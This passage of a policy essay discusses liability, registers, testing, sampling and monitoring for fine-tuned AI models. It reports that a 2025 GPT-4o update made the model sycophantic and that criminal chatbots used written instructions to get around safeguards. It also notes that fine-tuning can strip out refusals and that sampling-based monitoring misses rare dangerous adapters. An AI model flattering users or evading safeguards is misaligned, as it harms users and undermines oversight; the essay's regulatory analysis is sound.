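The result depends heavily on how much testing the provider does. Suppose the base model recommends a fatal dose in one answer out of 1,000. A provider that tests only 100 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no fatal dose (0.999¹⁰⁰), and could then blame the clinic. The law should therefore set a minimum number of tests and require one of them to use the conversation that led to the injury.

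A simple comparison of the two models would also be unfair to the biology company if its training had only removed refusals that hid capabilities the base model already had. If the modifier took all the blame, the original provider would have little reason to look for such capabilities before release. The comparison should therefore include versions of both models without refusals.

Hacker and Holweg would also introduce two lighter sets of duties to replace the EU's choice between full provider duties and none. Anyone making a substantial modification would assess its risks before release. For a minor one, an internal analysis and a written record would be enough, with liability if the model caused harm. Small firms could use templates. The clinic would probably qualify for the lighter of these two sets, but the law should add a short compulsory test of refusals to it.

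### Who is responsible in the three cases

The letters adapter is the simplest case, because one company trains, tests and hosts it. The user is responsible for the letters she sends, but the provider may also have to act when somebody complains. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew that its search suggestions were violating a person's rights. In a related case, the wife of a German president had sued Google for suggesting "prostitute" after her name. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to language models. If the adapter put a friend's diagnosis into a letter to someone else and the friend complained, a German court might expect the provider to prevent it from happening again, though courts elsewhere may disagree.

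An injured patient could sue the clinic under ordinary negligence law. The EU's new product liability rules treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer only if they then make it available on the market, and the clinic keeps its model in-house. But there may be nobody with a duty to check the model before a patient is injured. An exemption should therefore create that duty and assign it to a named person, such as the clinic's medical director, who would sign the test results and have the authority to stop staff using the model.

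For the laboratory model, the provider should answer to the regulator for testing and withdrawing it, since only the provider can do both. The company should be responsible for describing its purpose honestly, for the quality of its grader and for controlling access among its staff. An outside biosecurity specialist, bound to secrecy, would be better than either at judging whether the company's unpublished results could teach the model something dangerous, since the provider may lack the expertise and the company has an interest in playing down the danger.

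### A register and a test before activation

A register lets a regulator find the affected models when someone discovers a fault. If researchers find that one version of a training program damages refusals, the provider needs to know which adapters it trained with that version. Each entry should contain the base model, training method, date, general purpose and test results, but it doesn't need any letters or patient notes. The provider could keep the individual entries for its adapters and send the regulator only totals, while the clinic and the biology company would register their models directly.

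Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary register of modified models. Careful modifiers would be most likely to join, so it would be of little use for finding careless ones. Registration should be a condition of the exemption.

The provider should also have to test each adapter before activating it. On a service with many users, even a low rate of false alarms would affect many people. Suppose a provider has 2.5 million letters adapters and tests each one in 13 categories, as OpenAI does. If a harmless adapter has a 0.5% chance of failing each category and the failures are independent, 6.3% of harmless adapters will fail at least one (1 − 0.995¹³). About 158,000 people would have a harmless adapter blocked. The provider could retest each blocked adapter once with new questions and offer the base model in the meantime.

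### What a random sample can show

Automatic tests can miss a fault, so a regulator might also have experts examine a random sample of adapters in use. If a proportion p of all adapters is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty adapters in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest fault rate still plausible if the sample contains no faulty adapters. When n is large, this bound is close to 3 ÷ n.

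If a sample of 300 adapters contains no faulty ones, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%, which would mean 25,000 faulty adapters out of 2.5 million. The true number could also be zero, and there is no way to tell from the sample. The table is based on an assumed one hour of work per adapter and 1,800 working hours a year.

| Adapters examined, all without faults | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty adapters that could remain among 2.5 million | Staff-years |
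|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25,000 | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 | 1.7 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250 | 17 |

These figures hold only if an examiner always recognises a faulty adapter. If the fault appears in one answer out of 1,000 and the examiner reads 100 answers, the examiner has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A clean sample of 300 adapters would then be compatible with a fault rate of about 10%, or some 260,000 adapters.

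Sampling is good at finding common problems but almost useless for finding a rare, severe danger. If 5% of adapters had lost their refusals, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If exactly one of the 2.5 million adapters could help someone make a weapon, a sample of 30,000 would have a 1.2% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the regulator would have to examine 95% of the adapters.

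For rare dangers, it makes more sense to check the adapters most likely to be dangerous. Suppose automatic screening finds technical material from hazardous fields in the training sets of 2,500 adapters, and this group includes 80% of the dangerous ones. Examining the whole group would take 2,500 hours, whereas a random sample of the same size would include only about 0.1% of the dangerous adapters. The regulator still needs to examine a random sample of the rest to learn what the screening missed. It should choose the sample itself and not tell the provider in advance which adapters it will examine.

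### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known recent failure of pre-release testing, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in late April 2025 that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began reversing the update on 28 April, within days of releasing it.

OpenAI said on 2 May that several changes to the training had probably combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

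The update shows that a well-resourced provider can run many tests and still miss a fault that none of them measures. Users' approval was also a poor guide, because people may enjoy the behaviour that harms them. The update wasn't an individual modification, so it can't be used to estimate how often such modifications go wrong.

People noticed the fault quickly because millions had the same model and could compare their experiences. The user of a letters adapter has nobody to compare with. If her adapter became steadily more flattering because the provider retrained it every night on her own ratings, she might never complain. Because public complaints are less likely to reveal problems with individual modifications, these modifications need automatic comparisons with the base model after release.

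### Recorded harm from modified models

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image generators. In 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, reported that offenders were fine-tuning image models on pictures of known victims. It found a page with links to models of 128 named victims. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them women. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. Many were small adapters, which can take about 20 pictures to train.

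Each of these adapters was trained on one person's likeness with very little compute. A badly drafted exemption that required only low compute and data about one person would cover them. Requiring users to train on their own material would exclude these adapters only if the provider checked whose material it was.

There is much less evidence for language models. Criminals sell chatbots under names such as WormGPT, but it is hard to establish whether anyone has fine-tuned them. The security firm Cato Networks examined two in 2025 and found that they ran on the existing models Grok and Mixtral. The sellers had written instructions to get around the safeguards, and Cato could only suggest that they might also have fine-tuned a model. Hacker and Holweg also have to assume in one of their examples that fine-tuning data caused a model to falsely accuse a law professor of misconduct.

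Public incident databases are of limited use for finding incidents that involve modified models. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer and deployer of each system and the people it allegedly harmed. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news articles. Both depend heavily on news reports, which rarely mention modifications, so a search for "fine-tuned" would miss most of the relevant cases.

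Incident reports under an exemption should identify the base model and the modification, and record whether the unmodified base model gives the same answer to the same input. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could report incidents to the original developer, which would help the developer notice faults that affect several customers. People other than the user also need a way to report problems, because the recipient of a fraudulent letter has more reason to report it than the sender does.

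Investigators can make the comparison only if the provider still has the version involved. If the provider retrained each 0.4-gigabyte adapter every night and kept every version for 90 days, it would need 90 million gigabytes of storage for 2.5 million users. Retraining less often would be more practical, as would keeping one version a month and the information needed to recreate the others. Recreating them would require keeping the letters, so users should be able to choose less frequent training instead.

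### The privacy cost of monitoring

Monitoring's intrusion on users depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Suppose each of the 2.5 million users writes four letters a day, and a classifier flags one harmless letter in 1,000. It would flag 10,000 harmless letters a day. At two minutes a letter, 42 staff would spend their whole working day reading them. If the classifier also caught ten fraudulent letters a day, 99.9% of the letters staff read would be harmless.

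A provider could reduce the loss of privacy from monitoring by having software check letters first, storing only those it flags and deleting them after a short time. Staff would read letters only after repeated flags or a complaint. This would miss some one-off frauds, which seems acceptable for a tool that writes letters. The exemption should also forbid the provider from using monitoring records for advertising or further training.

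The AWS page on classifiers describes detection as fully automated, with no human review of inputs or outputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a later page for its European cloud, allows Amazon to store or review them in limited circumstances. A user who relied on the first page might not expect a person to read their text, so the exemption should require providers to tell users when this may happen.

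Microsoft says that when its service tests a model before release, it doesn't store training data for the evaluation and keeps only the final result, deployable or not deployable. This protects the customer, but a regulator investigating an incident would want to know how narrowly the model had passed. Keeping the score in each category would show this without exposing the data.

The clinic should keep its usage records on its own premises because they contain information about patients. An inspector could visit, run test questions on the clinic's machine and leave with only the scores. Monitoring is easier to justify for the laboratory model, since a single harmful answer could have serious consequences and the users are employees at work. The company's queries could still reveal what drug it is developing, so the provider should let only a few named staff see them.

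### Withdrawing a model

Providers already withdraw fine-tuned models for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI normally gives customers months of notice but reserves the right to withdraw models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

Users may resist the suspension of an exempt model. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. Many had become attached to a style that OpenAI called "overly flattering". GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until February 2026. A user could become similarly attached to an adapter trained on their own letters, and a provider that earns money from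 the adapter has a reason to delay suspending it. The regulator should therefore have the power to order a suspension, with a quick appeal for the provider.

A suspension should cover only the adapters that the fault affects. If one user has trained an adapter on a stranger's letters, the provider can switch off that adapter alone. If the shared training program is faulty, the provider may have to suspend all 2.5 million adapters. Until it has retrained them, it could offer each user the base model with a few of that user's letters in the input.

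Only the clinic can withdraw its modified model, so it should keep a tested copy of the unmodified base model. Staff can then switch to the base model the same day if the regulator orders them to stop using the modified one. The clinic should also record every machine that holds the modified weights.
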